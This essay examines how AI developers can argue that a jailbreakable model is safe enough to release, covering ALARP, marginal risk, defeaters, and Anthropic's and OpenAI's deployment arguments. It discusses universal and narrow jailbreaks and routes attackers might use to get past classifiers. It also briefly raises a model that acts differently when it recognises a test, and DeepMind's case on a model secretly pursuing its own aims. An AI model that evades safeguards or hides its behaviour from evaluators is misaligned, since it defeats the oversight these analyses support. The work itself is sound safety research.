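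ALARP developed around accidents, and Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have historically kept safety and security cases separate. Misuse differs from accidents in several ways, one of which is that attackers adapt. Unlike corrosion in a pipe, they respond to safeguards by looking for whatever the developer has left unprotected, so a safeguard's benefit can disappear soon after release. ALARP can accommodate adaptation to some extent, because HSE expects companies to review whether a risk is still ALARP as knowledge changes. For jailbreaks, the reviews would have to be almost continuous, and the developer would have to estimate benefits using testers who adapt to its defences.

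The probabilities are also barely known. HSE allows for this by having assessors build credible scenarios, ranging from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one, and give more weight to the consequences. For example, an assessor might assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer. An AI developer could similarly assume that a universal jailbreak exists and ask which further measures would be worth taking. That avoids estimating the chance of a jailbreak, but somebody still has to choose the scenario. In the table, raising the assumed deaths per attack from 100 to 1,000 makes the second step compulsory with a factor of 10.

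Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would seem to make the severity infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, but it is hard to see how. If the harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate to reducing the risk, and the developer would have to take every measure, including never releasing the model. HSE instead holds that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are, which puts the activity in the unacceptable region without any comparison of costs. ALARP can work for an attack that might kill thousands, but a developer also needs an absolute limit for the very worst outcomes, such as human extinction.

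The people at risk have not agreed to it. Someone who dies in an epidemic may never have used the model that helped to start it. HSE's limits partly account for this by allowing only a tenth as much risk for the public as for workers. According to HSE, its framework originated in a recommendation by Frank Layfield, who led the Sizewell B inquiry and held that evaluations of risk should be based on public opinion. Elected governments and public consultation can provide a kind of collective consent. But a leading AI model could harm people in countries that have no influence over its developer, so a national regulator could only partly answer this objection.

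Finally, AI has little settled good practice, and HSE decides most ALARP cases by checking whether a company follows good practice. It rarely needs a calculation. For a new technology, it expects companies to follow whatever good practice exists and then work out from first principles whether they should do more.

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI propose a Minimal Standard for Safeguards that could fill some of this gap. It covers AI help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Under the standard, developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds FAR.AI lists can reliably extract usable help. According to FAR.AI, developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several companies already use. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro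 fell short of it.

HSE treats good practice similarly, as a minimum that applies regardless of a company's own risk estimate. A developer whose model fell short would have to show that its other measures protected people at least as well. Meeting the standard would not be enough to show that the risk was ALARP, and Timm and colleagues say that it does not guarantee a secure model. HSE counts a standard as good practice only if it has recognised it, usually after discussion with employers, unions and others, so it is not enough for a few companies to meet the standard. FAR.AI has no comparable authority, so a regulator would have to adopt its standard or develop another.

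### Thresholds, margins and benefits

A fixed threshold is simpler than ALARP. The developer releases the model if its estimate of expected harm is below T. This sets a firm limit, but it gives the developer no reason to take a cheap measure that would halve the remaining harm. HSE avoids this problem by requiring companies to keep reducing risks that are already below its upper limit.

Few AI developers have a risk threshold like T. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they mostly use capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can do certain dangerous things. These thresholds are a proxy for risk, but they often leave out factors that affect it, such as who might attack. US aviation rules, by contrast, limit the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour.

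A developer can make a threshold more cautious by adding a margin for uncertainty. The top of Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic was 13 times the central estimate. To be 95% sure of staying below T, a developer with similar uncertainty would need a central estimate of one-thirteenth of T. A margin of 20% or 30% might be ample for a well-understood machine, but it would give almost no protection here.

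Another approach is to weigh the benefits of a release against its harms. Meta's framework provides for this when a model is below its "critical" level (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). Ignoring benefits seems perverse when a model may help to develop medicines or repair software. But HSE objects that simply balancing costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify any danger. The benefits and harms also go to different people, since users and shareholders gain from the release while the victims of an attack may gain nothing.

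ALARP also involves weighing, but it favours safety and applies only to risks below the upper limit. It counts the loss of a model's benefits as a downside of withholding or restricting the model.

### The argument that a release adds little

Developers often compare a model's risk with what is already available. Anthropic did so when it said that its safeguards brought Fable 5's risk to a level comparable with that of models on the market. The added risk is called marginal risk, and the argument for accepting it can be set out as follows:

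1. Other companies already offer a model with similar dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards.
2. Anyone who would misuse the new model could do as much harm with the existing one.
3. Releasing the new model therefore adds little expected harm.
4. A release that adds little expected harm is acceptable.

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's framework had a similar clause, under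 which Anthropic would also call for US regulation to reduce the total risk.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring the increase in risk when AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. A developer should not count attacks that would have happened anyway. The increase should be an absolute number, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Clymer and colleagues follow this advice in their uplift formula.

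The first premise is hard to verify. Williams and colleagues point out that companies may exaggerate what their models can do and keep some of their safeguards secret. A developer could therefore overestimate the danger from a rival's model and wrongly weaken its own safeguards. Comparing particular outputs, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report, is easier but covers only those outputs.

A company with the most capable model may not be able to use the argument. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor biological capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

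The second premise can fail even when two models are equally capable. A popular company's model may reach many more people, including some who would never have looked for the alternative. Williams and colleagues add that attackers can combine models with different strengths to do more harm than they could with any one of them.

Even if each release adds little risk, the additions accumulate. If each one raises the risk by 5% over the previous level, fourteen releases nearly double it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from a baseline of the riskiest models already available. The fourteenth release would add 5% relative to existing models, but the total risk would then be 98% higher than without modern AI. The paper finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they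 use.

The uplift formula has the same ambiguity. In the invented example, novices without any AI model succeed 0.06 times a year, and a new model with weak safeguards raises this to 0.29. If rival models had already raised it to 0.28, the new model's developer could report an uplift of only 0.01, even though AI had made successful attacks almost five times as common. Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks has a similar moving baseline.

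The fourth premise also lets every company excuse itself by pointing to the others. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if developers may count the models they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly because it expects the others to. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that institutions now use the concept of marginal risk to justify unacceptable risks. To adapt its example, suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 99.2%, and without any one of them it would still be 96%. Each developer adds only 3.2 percentage points, although each is extremely dangerous. One reply to the post is that people at AI companies rely instead on the belief that their work improves the odds of a good future, but that is a separate claim and would need its own evidence.

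Other industries use marginal comparisons more safely. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art. A railway operator can compare new signalling with signalling that regulators already accept, but nobody has to accept a rival's poorly guarded AI model as safe enough. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

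A marginal comparison is more useful for deciding how closely to examine a release than whether its risk is acceptable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would require the most intensive testing and outside audits for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below them. It adds that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm a model could cause later. A developer that relies on marginal risk should therefore also report the change from a fixed baseline and keep the total below a limit that does not rise with each release.

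### What laws and company policies require

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says the Code calls for risk acceptance criteria that include a safety margin. Companies write these criteria themselves. Williams and colleagues say the Code appears to let a company compare its model with open models when deciding how well to protect it from theft, but that it is less clear whether the same applies to safeguards against misuse.

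California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and reduces that risk, but the law does not set an acceptable level of risk. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have been closer to ALARP, because a court or regulator could have ruled on what was reasonable. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that largely follow California's approach.

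Companies' own criteria therefore matter a great deal, but they differ between companies and change over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers differ in how they define levels of risk, how often they test, and how much of a buffer they leave before a threshold. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks undisclosed changes to these frameworks, quotes one that originally ruled out releasing a "high" risk model externally. A later version allows deployment if the developer has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or below.

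An earlier version of xAI's framework required a model's dishonesty rate to be below 50% on a test called MASK for deployment. This was easy to check, but a model could meet it and still give an attacker very useful advice. In the later version, xAI says it will judge each systemic risk, and the overall risk, against acceptance criteria that include a margin of security. This is closer to what a safety case needs, though a reviewer would still have to know the limit and the size of the margin.

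Under HSE's system, the company decides which safety measures to adopt, but it has to prove that any measure it rejects would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Inspectors can challenge its decisions, and the regulator decides what counts as good practice. An AI developer usually chooses its own criterion, estimates the risk and decides whether the model passes, and it loses revenue if the model fails.

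## Defeaters and how much doubt may remain

A developer that judges its own model may easily overlook weaknesses in its safety case. Safety engineers therefore search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning in the case. They must then remove each defeater, change the system, or decide that the remaining doubt is small enough to accept.

### Three kinds of defeater

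Suppose an engineer argues that a bridge is safe because an inspector found no cracks in it.

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. For example, the bridge sags whenever a lorry crosses it.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The inspector may have examined a different bridge.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if accurate, does not support the claim. The inspector may have examined only the surface, when cracks in this kind of steel start inside.

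If the only defeaters are undermining or undercutting ones, the bridge may still be safe, but the engineer no longer has a good reason to say it is.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters, most influentially in his 1987 work on how people revise conclusions as they learn more. In their 2013 paper *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein added undermining defeaters and applied all three kinds to safety arguments. They drew on Francis Bacon's idea that people justify a claim by eliminating reasons to doubt it. Their method became known as eliminative argumentation.

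In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made defeaters part of a broader method for writing and reviewing safety cases. The safety case's author builds a positive argument that the system is safe, and then the author and reviewers look for ways to defeat it. In eliminative argumentation, the author instead tries to refute every reason the system might be unsafe.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out rules for handling a defeater. As soon as someone attaches a doubt to a claim, that claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. In the misuse safety case, a doubt about whether managers would withdraw a profitable model would leave C2.1 unsupported, along with C2 and C0, which depend on it. If the doubt proves mistaken, the safety case's author refutes it and can keep the exchange on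 file for later reviewers who have the same worry. If the doubt proves correct, the author has to change the argument or the system, or accept the flaw as a residual risk if it is minor enough. A correct doubt usually leaves the claim unsupported rather than false, since the claim might be true for some other reason.

### Counting the doubts removed

Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence in a claim by counting doubts. If reviewers list n doubts and the author eliminates i of them, confidence is "i out of n". One example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. They list six doubts and eliminate four, so confidence is 4 out of 6, which is not a probability of 67%. They are more interested in the two remaining doubts, which are that the people in the trials may have been unusual and that the conditions of use may have been unusual.

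Removing a doubt is a reason for more confidence, but *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the method does not define how much more. Doubts also differ in importance. A developer could report removing 9 out of 10 doubts when those nine were minor and the remaining one is that criminals already have a universal jailbreak.

A more serious objection is that the count ignores doubts nobody has listed. A careless reviewer who thinks of only ten doubts may score 10 out of 10, while a diligent one reviewing the same case scores 38 out of 40. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that people can always find more doubts. In practice, they say, authors stop when no further doubt seems credible, but an overconfident author will stop too early.

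Comparing the lists of two separate review teams can give a rough estimate of how many doubts both teams missed. Suppose one team lists 20 doubts, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found two thirds of the second team's doubts, so its 20 are probably about two thirds of a total of 30. Together the teams listed 25, leaving about 5 that neither found. If only 3 doubts appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 100, of which the teams would have found 32. Reviewers with similar training tend to notice the same things, so the true number of missing doubts is probably higher than this estimate.

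*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether removing a defeater should increase confidence or only restore it to its earlier level. The answer seems to depend on how good the search for defeaters was. Suppose a decision-maker is 80% confident in a claim, and a review would have a 50% chance of finding a fatal flaw if there were one. If the review finds none, confidence should rise to about 89%. If the review had only a 5% chance of finding the flaw, confidence should rise to only about 81%, however many trivial doubts the reviewers raised and removed.

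### Is a known jailbreak a defeater?

If a developer claims that nobody can get past its safeguards, any jailbreak rebuts the claim. Clymer and colleagues make a weaker claim, that the model does not raise expected harm above a threshold T. A known jailbreak defeats their argument only if it means the estimate of harm is too low or gives reason to distrust that estimate.

The invented example used earlier assumes that each successful attack kills 100 people. The uplift is then about 23 expected deaths a year with safeguards that take up 0.2 days of an attacker's time per request, compared with 51 without safeguards. Suppose the developer has set T at 30.

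The first case is a narrow jailbreak of a kind that the developer predicted. It rebuts none of the developer's claims, because the red team found similar ones. The time needed to find them is already part of the evasion-cost curve, and the 23 deaths include the harm they are likely to cause. But the developer must have written its prediction down before release, or it could describe every jailbreak as expected. The number of such jailbreaks must also match the prediction. If the developer predicted about 20 a month and outsiders report 40, the total is surprising even though no single report is. If the prediction is right and people find jailbreaks independently of one another, the chance of 40 or more in a month is less than 1 in 10,000.

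A narrow jailbreak that outsiders found and the red team missed is an undercutting defeater. The red team's records of its testing are still accurate, but the jailbreak casts doubt on whether those results predict what will happen in deployment. Fixing the jailbreak does not remove this doubt, because the red team may have missed others for the same reason.

How much doubt a jailbreak creates depends on who found it and how long it took. A jailbreak that took a professional 300 hours is no evidence against the claim that red-teamers outmatch novices, but one that took a novice a single evening is. Suppose the developer was 90% confident in that claim, and the chance that a novice makes such a discovery in the first month is 10% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. After the discovery, the developer should be only 60% confident.

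To restore its confidence, the developer has to find out why the red team missed the jailbreak. If the test requests did not include the relevant task, the fault is in C2.2.1.2 and specialists need to write a better set. If the testers lacked skill or time, the fault is in C2.2.1.4. If the deployed system differed from the tested one, the fault is in C2.2.1.3. The developer could then check the repair by comparing outsiders' later reports with what the improved red team had already found. If the team had independently found nine of the next ten jailbreaks reported, much less doubt would remain.

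A universal jailbreak that the developer cannot fix soon is a rebutting defeater. Once attackers have one, expected harm rises towards 51 deaths a year. The claim that risk is below 30 deaths a year is then false, and better evidence from the original tests cannot change that.

The exception is if the developer restricts access in time, which is the last resort in the policies of Clymer and colleagues. If only vetted customers kept access, and they included a tenth of the potential attackers, expected harm would be about 5 deaths a year. The developer would need a new safety case for this smaller deployment, because the old one described different users.

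Some jailbreaks fall between these cases. A universal jailbreak known only to a trusted tester has not yet raised the risk to 51, but it undercuts any claim that others will take long to find one. A narrow jailbreak can by itself rebut the claim about T if a single answer is dangerous enough.

### Ten doubts about the misuse safety case

The table lists doubts a reviewer could raise about the argument by Clymer and colleagues. The last column gives what the developer could still claim if it could not remove the doubt.

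| Doubt | Target | Kind | Evidence that would remove it | What the developer could still claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can do as much damage through another pathway | C1 | Rebutting | Capability tests on pathways that outside experts have listed | Risk through pathway Y alone is below T |
| Managers will keep a profitable model online | C2.1 | Undercutting | Drills and past withdrawals | The company has a written policy |
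| The test requests came mostly from well-defended stages | C2.2.1.2 | Undermining | Similar results on a second set by other specialists | Attackers need a certain time for the stages tested |
| The developer changed the safeguards after the test | C2.2.1.3 | Undermining | A retest of the deployed version | The old version was hard to jailbreak |
| Some attackers will search for longer than any tester did | C2.2.1.4 | Undercutting | Searches lasting months by a few skilled testers | Short searches are unlikely to succeed |
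| The model behaves differently when it recognises a test | C2.2.1.5 | Undermining | Matching behaviour on realistic, disguised tests | The model refuses when it recognises a test |
| Users return within hours of a ban | C2.2.2 | Rebutting | Records of how long returning users took | Risk is below T even if bans cause no delay, if a new calculation supports this |
| A capable model attracts new attackers | C2.2.3 | Undercutting | Surveys and crime data from before and after release | One set of safeguards is better than another |
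| After a universal jailbreak, attackers need only days | C2.2.4 | Rebutting | Timed trials of the model without safeguards | Risk from slower attacks is below T |
| A thief can copy the model's weights | C3 | Rebutting | Security audits and attempted break-ins by hired testers | Risk is below T while the weights stay secret |

Whether a fact is an undercutting or a rebutting defeater depends on which part of the argument it challenges. For example, a capable model attracts new attackers. This undercuts the inference from how hard the safeguards are to evade to how much harm to expect, and it rebuts the assumption that the number of attempts is fixed.

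It is hard to put probabilities on doubts like these. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini play different experts and estimate the probability that each of eight doubts about a cyber inability argument was correct. The panel gave a 67% probability to the doubt that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. But seven of the eight estimates were between 62% and 73%, which suggests the panel could hardly distinguish between the doubts.

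### How much doubt the argument can carry

A developer's estimate of risk is separate from its confidence in the argument behind that estimate. Barrett and colleagues compare the two to a weather forecaster's prediction of sunshine and the forecaster's record of being right 19 times out of 20. Because T is a limit on expected harm, the developer also has to count the harm that would follow if its argument were wrong.

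In the example, expected harm is 23 deaths a year if the argument is right and 51 if the safeguards turn out to be useless. If q is the chance that they are useless, the total stays below T as long as

```
23(1 − q) + 51q < 30,   so   q < 0.25
```

The developer could therefore accept up to a 25% chance of being wrong. If being wrong meant 510 deaths a year, the limit would be about 1.4%. The developer could accept more doubt if it could correct failures quickly. If it always noticed the failure and repaired the safeguards within two months, a year with one such failure would lead to about 28 expected deaths, assuming that harm is spread evenly over the year. The rate would be above T during those two months, but the yearly total would stay below it.

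Even modest confidence in the whole argument requires great confidence in its parts. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of a safety case and found that 95% confidence in its conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component. The misuse safety case has 11 claims at its lowest level. If the developer were 95% confident in each and errors were independent, it could be only about 57% confident that all 11 were true. To be 95% confident overall, it would need to be about 99.5% confident in each claim, including the claim that managers would withdraw the model.

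A second argument can strengthen a safety case if either argument alone would be enough to support it. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that jailbreaks will be slow to find, and 90% confident that it would restrict the model in time if they were found quickly. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 99%. They may not be independent, since a company that rushes its red-teaming may also be reluctant to restrict the model.

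Many safety engineers distrust these calculations. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively. Bloomfield and colleagues use such numbers to decide which parts of an argument need more work, not whether the system is safe enough to release. That is probably their best use here too, since nobody can say whether confidence in C2.1 should be 80% or 95%.

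### Residual doubts

Assurance 2.0 has three categories for the doubts that remain. Barrett and colleagues tentatively propose a fourth, contextual doubt, because they think the other three may not cover changes outside the developer's control.

| Category | What is in doubt | Example for a model that users can jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | Whether the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one | Each pathway is below T, but together they exceed it |
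| Evidential | Whether the evidence is good enough | Automated graders miss some successful jailbreaks |
| Interior | Whether a sound-looking step applies in this setting | A method for predicting break-ins by novices may not apply to organised groups |
| Contextual | Whether the outside world will stay as the developer assumes | Laboratory suppliers stop checking their customers |

Because small doubts can add up to a large one, Assurance 2.0 separates minor doubts, whose number the developer must control, from negligible ones, which would not matter even in large numbers. In the example, the developer has a margin of 7 deaths a year between its estimate and T. If each unpredicted narrow jailbreak adds 0.3 expected deaths, the developer can leave ten unfixed. Thirty would take the total above T, even though the developer would accept every one of them if it judged each separately.

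Some doubts are too vague to measure. According to Barrett and colleagues, a developer that cannot foresee new kinds of cyberattack may promise to monitor for them after release, but it cannot estimate the risk that monitoring will miss them without knowing what the attacks would be. The same is true of a developer that relies on monitoring to catch jailbreaks nobody has thought of yet. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on society's ability to withstand an attack, which would help whether or not the developer detected it.

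### When a developer may accept a defeater

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues gave a strict verdict on the doubt remaining in Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind argued that, to do so, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

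One defeater the reviewers found was a counterexample to DeepMind's assumption that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024 disrupted 8.5 million computers without anyone acting stealthily. The reviewers also judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the ability to act stealthily in deployment. Red-team results have the same weakness when a developer uses them to predict what the public will find.

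DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself and called them important, but said its argument would hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They concluded that if a safety case has unmitigated defeaters, "the residual risks cannot be accepted".

Taken literally, this would rule out releasing almost any model that its developer knows people can jailbreak. It also seems to conflict with Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped create and which allows authors to accept a defeater as a residual risk. But the reviewers also recommend that defeaters remain only if the developer has assessed, communicated and accepted their risk. So they seem to object to accepting a doubt without assessing it first.

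On that reading, the developer in the example could accept a narrow jailbreak that added 0.3 expected deaths, if it published the estimate and someone with the proper authority agreed. It could not accept a universal jailbreak that raised the total to 51, because the estimate would show that the risk was too high. A complete ban on accepting defeaters could discourage developers from recording them.

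The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release or had written it only as research. They applied the standard for a release, so their verdict is less damaging if the safety case was only research.

### What a record should hold

An accepted doubt is of little use to later reviewers if they cannot tell why someone accepted it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and sets out 16 criteria for recording defeaters. It turns these into a one-page card that records what the doubt is, why it matters, who assessed it, when and where it arises, and how the developer is dealing with it. The card also gives the doubt's status, such as open, mitigated or residual.

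One of their examples concerns a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety case assumed that more sensors would make detection more reliable, but badly calibrated sensors can reinforce one another's errors. The card records this, along with a partial fix and the fact that the fix is not available on every drone. An invented card for a jailbreak might look like this:

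| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Open |
| What | An outside tester found a narrow jailbreak, which casts doubt on the step from red-team results to deployment |
| Why | The tester needed 6 hours, and the red team had spent 400 hours on similar requests without success |
| Who | Two red-teamers and an outside specialist assessed the report |
| When | The tester found it five weeks after release |
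| Where | It works on one version of the model, on every cloud service |
| How | A retrained classifier stops 95 of 100 repeat attempts, but nobody has tested variants |
| Residual risk | 0.3 expected deaths a year |

Gohar and colleagues do not include a separate field for who accepted the residual risk or when that acceptance expires. A jailbreak record needs both, because an obscure technique may become widely known within a month.

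The cards have had little testing. Gohar and colleagues worked through two examples and left user studies for later. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer fills its records with easy doubts and omits the serious ones. The cards could then make a weak case look thorough.

### Confirmation bias and outside reviewers

Critics have long argued that safety cases encourage people to look for evidence that a system is safe and to ignore evidence that it is not. Their best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the safety case as paperwork, left many hazards unresolved, and missed the dangers that led to the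 fire.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson recommends trying to show that a system is unsafe, to counter this bias. Feakins and colleagues describe a related objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases for AI have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect such evidence, but accept that a bad one can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made.

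Searching for defeaters is meant to correct this bias, and *Assurance 2.0* calls one of its search tools an antidote to it. But developers who search their own argument may still choose doubts they know they can answer. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend three rounds of challenge: by the team that wrote the case, by colleagues who did not work on it, and by outsiders. They compare the process to a trial, in which the defence and the prosecution are biased in opposite directions.

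Some evidence suggests that outsiders find problems insiders miss. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system whose external reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved credited the reviewers' different mindset, since they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe. The DeepMind reviewers also found new problems. But these individual successes do not establish how often outside reviewers miss a serious flaw.

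Unlike a trial, an AI review has no prosecutor who can demand documents and no judge who decides the case. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had little contact with the company and no access to its unpublished hazard analysis, if it had one. They had to choose their own definition of severe harm because the published safety case did not include one. Six people worked about one day a week for three months. They completed one round of criticism and could not require a reply.

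Independent review did not prevent the loss of the Nimrod either, since an independent adviser had endorsed its safety case. Reviewers are more likely to find the serious defeaters if their job is to find faults, their pay does not depend on the verdict, and they can see the developer's unpublished evidence. For a model that users can jailbreak, that evidence would include failed repairs, unread alerts, and jailbreaks the developer has kept confidential. Even then, outside review will not prevent a dangerous release unless someone other than the developer can delay it, or the developer has agreed in advance to answer the reviewers before releasing the model.

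## How the argument has fared in real deployments

In May 2025, Anthropic published an early argument for releasing a model, Claude Opus 4, despite jailbreaks. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tests related to weapons, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model was dangerous. It could therefore no longer rely on the inability argument, so as a precaution it turned on a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

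### The ASL-3 report as an argument

Anthropic's policy required these protections to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean identifying the most likely ways AI could help someone build such a weapon and adding significant obstacles to each. It rejected stricter readings that would have required it to guard against every path to harm or make its safeguards work every time.

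This objective has no threshold T. Anthropic wrote that nobody could confidently put a number on the risk because there were no solid real-world statistics, and the very wide ranges in published estimates suggest that it was right. But "significant obstacles" describes only how hard misuse is, so a developer could make jailbreaking ten times harder and still leave more risk than a regulator would accept. When Anthropic adopted the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and in its report it mainly argues that this is no longer true.

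Anthropic assumed that an attacker would need sustained help from the model, and considered seven ways to get it.

| Route to sustained help | Anthropic's main reason for expecting little risk |
|---|---|
| A publicly known universal jailbreak | Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and Anthropic would notice and fix them |
| A universal jailbreak that the attacker discovers | The attacker would have to find it well before everyone who reports or posts jailbreaks |
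| A secret universal jailbreak bought from someone else | The seller would have to avoid every buyer who might report it |
| A trusted customer's exemption from the classifiers | Anthropic vets these customers and monitors their use |
| Stolen model weights | Security controls would stop most thieves |
| Weights that someone else stole and shared | The thief would have to distribute the model without Anthropic noticing |
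| Harmless-looking questions | The classifiers are designed to block such attempts |

Splitting the argument up this way is good practice because a reviewer can attack each reason separately. The reasons are not equally strong. Anthropic published test results on how hard universal jailbreaks are to find, which bear on the first three routes. For harmless-looking questions, it said only what the classifiers are meant to do. To support the claim that they do it, Anthropic would have to ask people to pursue a harmful project through such questions and measure how far they got.

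The most detailed results came from a public challenge to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Those four spent an estimated 50 hours on average, and none spent less than 33. Even after getting seven answers, all four needed at least three hours of active effort to get the eighth.

The three hours spent on each answer may matter more than the initial 50-hour search. In the invented example for the uplift model, attackers succeed 0.57 times a year without safeguards. A single 50-hour search would lower that only to 0.51, but if each answer also took three hours, it would fall to about 0.18. The real protection could be greater, because nearly everyone in the challenge failed to finish, and a real attacker would have no grader to confirm that an answer was right.

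It is less clear how far the results apply to the system that Anthropic released. The challenge tested an earlier classifier on chemical weapons, while the classifiers on Opus 4 initially covered only biological ones. Anthropic acknowledged that the deployed classifiers were smaller and designed to raise fewer false alarms, both of which might make them weaker. To compare the two systems, it ran both on attacks from an earlier bounty programme. The new system blocked 98.3% and the old one 93.1%. This is some reassurance, but attackers had designed those attacks against an early version of the classifiers.

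In another test, the new system blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts, which applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. The roughly 30 prompts that got through could include a universal jailbreak, because a technique that worked on all 25 questions would produce only 25 failures. If instead 30 different techniques each worked once, the failures would be of little use to an attacker. Anthropic did not publish how the failures were distributed across techniques.

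Anthropic also argued that jailbroken answers were poor. Across the eight chemical questions, their scores were about 70% of those for answers from a model without safeguards. However, testers moved on as soon as an answer reached the passing score, so the difference is partly due to the rules of the challenge. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than those from the model without safeguards.

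Anthropic said a named officer would investigate any change that could materially weaken the argument and take "appropriate corrective action within 30 days". This resembles the one-month grace period that Clymer and colleagues describe, although Anthropic did not set a level of risk that would start the period. It listed possible responses, such as extra classifiers and larger bounties, as examples rather than commitments, and did not include withdrawing the model among them.

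Anthropic published a redacted version of the report, leaving out the details of its threat models and its evidence that the protections work on other companies' cloud services. There are good reasons to keep information about weapons secret, but the threat models also justify the assumption that attackers need weeks of help. Outsiders can follow the reasoning that builds on this assumption, but they have to take the assumption itself on trust.

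### OpenAI's argument for Astra

OpenAI made its case for GPT-6 Astra in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026. The inability argument failed much more decisively for Astra than for Opus 4. In expert-led tests, OpenAI found that Astra could find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI therefore said its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from using the model this way.

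OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is a weaker claim and probably a more defensible one. But it did not define how small the risk had to be. It also announced this conclusion while still running a new wave of red-teaming. If the existing evidence was enough, OpenAI could have stated what result from the new tests would make it reconsider.

The main figure it gave about jailbreaks was the model's refusal rate on OpenAI's own cyber tests. Two days later, OpenAI added a more informative test in the system card. In this test, automated attackers converse with the model, adapt to its answers and get a fixed number of attempts. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. This is a much harder standard than an average refusal rate, because a model that resists 99% of independent attempts would resist 100 in a row only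 about 37% of the time.

OpenAI ran this test without the classifiers that protect the deployed model, so it probably understates how long a real jailbreak would take. A safety case based on how difficult the model is to jailbreak would need the same kind of test on the complete system, with results measured in hours or money.

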